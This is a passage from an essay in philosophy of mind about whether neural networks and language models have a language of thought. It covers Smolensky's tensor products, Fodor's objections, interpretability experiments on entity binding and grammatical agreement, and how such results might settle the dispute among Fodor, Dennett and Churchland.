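John as lover is then (0.6, 0.8, 1.2, 1.6), and Mary as loved is (2.4, −1.8, 0.8, −0.6). Adding them gives (3, −1, 2, 1) for "John loves Mary". The same procedure gives (2.6, 1.8, 2.2, −0.4) for "Mary loves John", so the two thoughts have different vectors even though they have the same parts.

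To find out who the lover is, the network multiplies each pair of numbers by the lover role and adds:

3 × 0.6 + (−1) × 0.8 = 1

2 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2

The answer is (1, 2), which is John. Smolensky shows that a network can recover the parts exactly as long as the structure doesn't exceed its capacity. Beyond that, the parts interfere with each other and the answers gradually get worse. This example has room for two roles, because each role is represented by only two numbers.

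Nesting one thought inside another multiplies the amount of numbers needed to represent it. If each item is represented by 100 numbers and each role by 10, a simple thought takes 1,000 numbers. Putting that thought into a further role, as in "Sue thinks that John loves Mary", takes 10,000, and another level takes 100,000.

### Is John in there?

Fodor and McLaughlin object that the constituent "John" doesn't occur anywhere in (3, −1, 2, 1). They argue that if it isn't there, it can't cause anything, and no process can respond to it. According to Aydede, they accuse Smolensky of confusing a vector that *represents* a structure with one that *has* it.

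We can sharpen the objection by splitting the same vector differently. We also get it by putting (3, 2) into the role (1, 0) and (−1, 1) into the role (0, 1). The numbers alone give us no reason to prefer John and Mary to these two other vectors. McAllister made the same point about patterns in data.

But the rest of the network can favour one split over another. Suppose later layers use (0.6, 0.8) to extract the lover. If a researcher replaces John's contribution with Sue's, and the network then behaves in every relevant way as if Sue loved Mary, John's contribution had its own effect on the network's behaviour. By Dennett's test, that makes it a cause, even if John's numbers aren't stored in a separate place.

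Aydede goes further and argues that the condition about parts occurring with the whole concerns only how a system is built. On this view, any system that meets the two original requirements has a language of thought, even if it meets them with vectors. Smolensky's invention would then be a new and interesting kind of language of thought, provided the network's operations respond to the structure. Aydede thinks nobody knew at the time whether they could. *Connectionist Languages of Thought* also defends Fodor and Pylyshyn's conclusion against the supposed counterexamples, though it rejects their argument for it. In *Tensor Products and Split-Level Architecture*, Guarini sides with Smolensky, claiming that tensor products can explain systematicity without a classical system underneath. Fodor was still unconvinced in 1997, when he published *Connectionism and the Problem of Systematicity (Continued)*.

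Smolensky denies that his networks merely implement symbols. He expects a network to satisfy many soft constraints at once instead of applying rules one after another, so rules for manipulating symbols would describe it only approximately. He still thinks the information it processes often has useful symbolic descriptions that we should take seriously, which is close to what Dennett says about beliefs. To find out whether Smolensky or Fodor is right about a particular network, we need to look at cases where an exact rule and an approximate one would give different results.

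### How a language model connects Alice with France

Researchers can look inside language models for parts that nobody designed them to have. In *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, Feng and Steinhardt (2023) told models that Alice lives in the capital of France and Bob in the capital of Thailand, then asked which city Bob lives in. To answer, a model has to track which person goes with which country.

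Feng and Steinhardt propose that the model adds a tag to each item, and that a person and a country belong together if they have matching tags. In their formula, the activation for a country a with tag k is

Γ(a, k) = f(a) + b(k)

Here f(a) represents the country and b(k) is the tag. The activation for a person has the same form, with its own set of tags.

They tested this on LLaMA 30B. They estimated the difference between the first tag and the second by averaging over many passages, then added it to the first country's activation and subtracted it from the second's. This should swap the tags and leave the countries unchanged. The table shows how often the model still gave the answer that matched the passage.

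| What the researchers changed | Correct about the first person | Correct about the second person |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 99% | 100% |
| Swapped the countries' tags | 0% | 3% |
| Swapped the people's tags | 0% | 1% |
| Swapped both sets of tags | 97% | 99% |
| Made the same changes with random vectors | 97–98% | 100% |

Swapping both sets restores the right answers, just as a cloakroom can safely swap the tickets on two coats if it also swaps the customers' tickets. Feng and Steinhardt found such tags in every sufficiently large model they examined from the LLaMA and Pythia families, and tags from one task worked in another. But they also found a question-answering task for which the model used a different method.

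The tag may be little more than an item's position in a list. *Representational Analysis of Binding in Language Models* (2024) reports that part of the activation encodes the order in which items appear, and that changing this part changes which items the model treats as belonging together.

That works well for two people but not for twenty. In *Mixing Mechanisms*, Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025) used longer lists and found three methods. A model can find the answer by its place in the list, by the item the question mentions, or by following a pointer straight to it.

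They separated these methods by moving an activation from one run to another. In the first run, Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie and Tim loves tea, and the question is what Tim loves. In the second run, Joe loves ale, Ann loves pie, Pete loves jam and Tim loves tea, and the question is what Ann loves. The researchers copied the activation at the end of the second question into the first run. If that activation means "second place", the answer should change from tea to jam. If it means "Ann", the answer should be ale, and if it points to pie, the answer should be pie.

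In Gemma 2 2B, a small model from Google, position determined the answer at the start and end of a list of twenty. In the middle, it accounted for only about 20% of the model's behaviour, and many of the other answers came from near the right position. A model combining all three methods predicted next-word probabilities with 95% agreement. Gur-Arieh and colleagues found a similar mixture in nine models with 2 to 72 billion parameters.

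### Does adding vectors give Fodor his parts?

These experiments provide better evidence for parts than the tensor product did, because researchers found the parts in working models and changed them one at a time. The tags also have the same effect whichever names or countries they are attached to. A process that responds to matching tags responds to form, which is how Fodor thinks thought works.

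But addition alone can't represent who loves whom. If a network added everything into a single vector, both thoughts would come out the same:

(John + lover) + (Mary + loved) = (Mary + lover) + (John + loved)

Smolensky's multiplication avoids this. Feng and Steinhardt's models avoid it in another way, by keeping the tagged items in separate activations, one for each word or part of a word. This is closer to a written sentence than to a tensor product, and it fits Fodor and McLaughlin's condition fairly well, because the activation for Alice occurs whenever the model has read the passage. But Smolensky considered separate storage places unnatural in a neural network.

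The boundary between an item and its tag is also partly conventional. If we add the same vector to every country and subtract it from every tag, the totals don't change, so Feng and Steinhardt can measure only the differences between tags. This shouldn't trouble Fodor, because he requires symbols to have a reliable effect, and the differences between tags have one.

The larger gap is that the experiments never tested the same item in both roles of a relation. The researchers drew people and countries from separate lists, and Gur-Arieh and colleagues did the same with people and foods. The experiments therefore don't show that a model can use the same representation of John as lover and as loved, which systematicity requires. They also don't test whether a whole thought can become part of another.

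The results for long lists look more like Smolensky's prediction than Fodor's. A mechanism that searched for an exact match would work as well in the tenth place as in the first. Fodor could call the blurring a fault in the machinery that leaves the symbols themselves intact. But when place accounts for a fifth of the behaviour, and two other methods account for much of the rest, the exact rule describes the behaviour only roughly.

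So adding vectors gives Fodor some of what he needs, namely parts that can change separately and affect the answer, but not yet a grammar. Even a grammar would show only how the model represents what it has read, since the model can keep track of who lives where in a story it treats as fiction. Feng and Steinhardt say they use "believes" for their models purely as shorthand.

### Could features replace beliefs?

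Churchland's bet is more likely to succeed for networks than for people. A neuroscientist who wants to predict what Ana will do from her brain has to record its activity first, while researchers who run a network already have its activations. But a theory based on features is still useful only if it takes less work than running the network again, or predicts what the network would do in situations nobody has tried.

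Suppose a coding agent is about to fix a program. If we say it thinks the fault is in the file that reads dates, and wants the tests to pass, we can predict that it will open that file, change it and run the tests again. Listing the features active at one word in one layer can take hundreds of bits, and the agent may write thousands of words before it finishes. To compete with the belief description, a researcher would have to find a handful of features that predict the same choices.

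But she might find one feature for the date reader and another for faults, with something that links them and something that marks the result as true. She would have found the belief, or at least a very good candidate for it, which would support Fodor rather than eliminate anything. The best features would support Churchland only if they cut across beliefs. For example, a single state might mix how likely something is with how much the user wants to hear it, and predict the agent's actions better than any separate belief and desire.

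It is also possible that nothing inside a network has a short description. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, has argued that if simple rules could tell whether an image contained a pedestrian, engineers would have solved the problem long ago. Futrell and Mahowald (2026) quote this in *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!* as an example of pessimism they reject. Even if Hinton is right, his view doesn't help Churchland, whose argument depends on someone finding a better theory. Without one, belief talk may remain the best short description we have.

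### Grammar as a test case

Linguists and philosophers are already having a similar argument about grammar, and they have experiments to draw on. In a *Behavioral and Brain Sciences* article published with commentaries from other researchers, Richard Futrell and Kyle Mahowald argue that notions such as "grammatical subject" are real patterns in Dennett's sense because they predict which sentences people and language models will accept, even if no circuit in the brain or the network matches them.

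Raphaël Millière likes this view but thinks it sets too low a standard for interpretability. Many statistical regularities count as real patterns, whereas linguists have traditionally treated a grammar as a hypothesis about a procedure for building sentences. He wants researchers to find out which procedure a model uses.

In "The key to the cabinets is on the table", for example, the verb has to agree with its subject, "key", not with the nearer noun, "cabinets". A researcher can run the model on this sentence and on one that starts "The keys", then copy the part of the activation that supposedly holds the subject's number from the second run into the first. If the model now gives "are" a higher probability than "is", and the same happens with many other sentences, it is probably using the subject's number in the way the grammar describes.

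Sutter and colleagues proved that a powerful enough map could produce this result for almost any procedure. Millière therefore proposes to allow only fairly simple maps, and to require the procedure to predict the effects of new interventions and the model's behaviour on unfamiliar kinds of sentence. He describes procedures that meet these conditions as a special class of real patterns, so in practice he judges inner states by a stricter version of Dennett's standard.

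Two studies that Futrell and Mahowald cite show why the procedure matters. In English we turn "The dog can swim" into "Can the dog swim?", and from examples like this a learner could infer either that the first auxiliary verb moves or that the auxiliary of the main clause moves. The rules differ for "The dog that is barking can swim", which the first rule turns into "Is the dog that barking can swim?" McCoy and colleagues found in 2018 that networks trained on such a task learned a rule based on word order. In 2025 Ahuja and colleagues used the same data with a different training objective, and their models learned the rule based on structure. So two networks that fit the same examples equally well can treat new sentences differently because they have learned different rules.

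Ryan Nefdt and James Ladyman ask whether the patterns are in the sentences people produce or in the minds that produce them. They also suspect that Futrell and Mahowald have reversed the levels in Dennett's picture. In the Game of Life, gliders emerge from simple underlying rules. Formal grammar, which is itself simple and exact, looks more like those rules than like the gliders.

Futrell and Mahowald reply that belief is a better analogy for grammar than the Game of Life, because grammar and belief are both simpler descriptions of the messy processes in a brain or a network. They use Dennett's example that people believe the moon isn't made of cheese without ever having thought about it. Probably nothing in the head consistently corresponds to such a belief, but attributing it still helps us predict what people will say.

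The reply answers the worry about which level is simpler, but the example is a weak argument against Fodor, because he requires an inner symbol only for beliefs that are currently active. His treatment of the chess program that gets its queen out early suggests a way to divide the argument about grammar too. He could agree that the rule of agreement needn't correspond to any circuit, since a rule can be built in. But he would insist that the model represents whether the subject is singular or plural, because the rule operates on that. Futrell and Mahowald could then be right about the rule, while Millière's method finds the information the rule uses.

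Futrell and Mahowald expect less tidy results than Millière does. They doubt that anyone will find a circuit that carries out a textbook procedure exactly, and they point out that brains won't contain one either. They think a more realistic hope is to show that related constructions depend on some of the same structure inside a model, as Boguraev and colleagues did in 2025 by intervening on it. Such a result is less than an exact match but more than a pattern in behaviour. If models turned out to have learned the formal structures that generative linguists propose, they would consider it a striking victory for those linguists. They also allow that models may have learned a full system that uses vectors to combine meanings, which researchers tried to build by hand in the early 2010s. By Aydede's standard, a model that worked out its thoughts with such a system would have a language of thought.

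### What finding would decide?

A single set of experiments could separate most of these possibilities. Researchers would start with a model whose behaviour is easy to predict by attributing beliefs to it, and fit one simple readout to its internal states on some topics. Then they would test the readout on other topics, negated statements, and thoughts inside other thoughts. They would also swap John and Mary in "John loves Mary", replace John with Sue, and check whether the model's later answers and actions changed to match. Finally, they would compare predictions from beliefs with predictions from features, using the same number of bits and the same computing time for each.

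| Result | What it would support |
|---|---|
| One short readout works throughout, and researchers can replace or rearrange the parts of a thought with the expected effects | Fodor, at least for this model |
| One short readout works, but the states have no parts that researchers can change separately | Inner beliefs without a language of thought |
| No short readout works, but attributing beliefs still predicts well | Dennett's claim that the two patterns can come apart, though Fodor would deny that the model has beliefs |
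| Features that don't correspond to beliefs predict better for the same cost | Churchland |

Whether the dispute dissolves depends on how people would respond to the results in the table, so the results alone would not show that it does. If Fodor's followers accepted an inner state as a belief purely because it predicted the model's behaviour and altering it changed that behaviour, they would be using Dennett's standard. If they still refused to call a system a believer when it behaved like one but lacked the right internal structure, a real disagreement would remain about what the word "belief" applies to.

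The results would also be about a network, while Fodor's theory is about people. Philip Resnik, another of the commentators, warns that two systems can solve the same problem in different ways, as when sharks find prey by sensing electricity and dolphins by listening for echoes. Futrell and Mahowald answer that a dolphin scientist could still learn a lot from a shark. Results about a network could damage Fodor's argument without showing anything directly about the brain. Fodor and Dennett both took seriously the idea that only a language-like system could produce so many new thoughts from limited resources, because nobody knew of another way. If a network provided another way, Fodor would need evidence from brains themselves.
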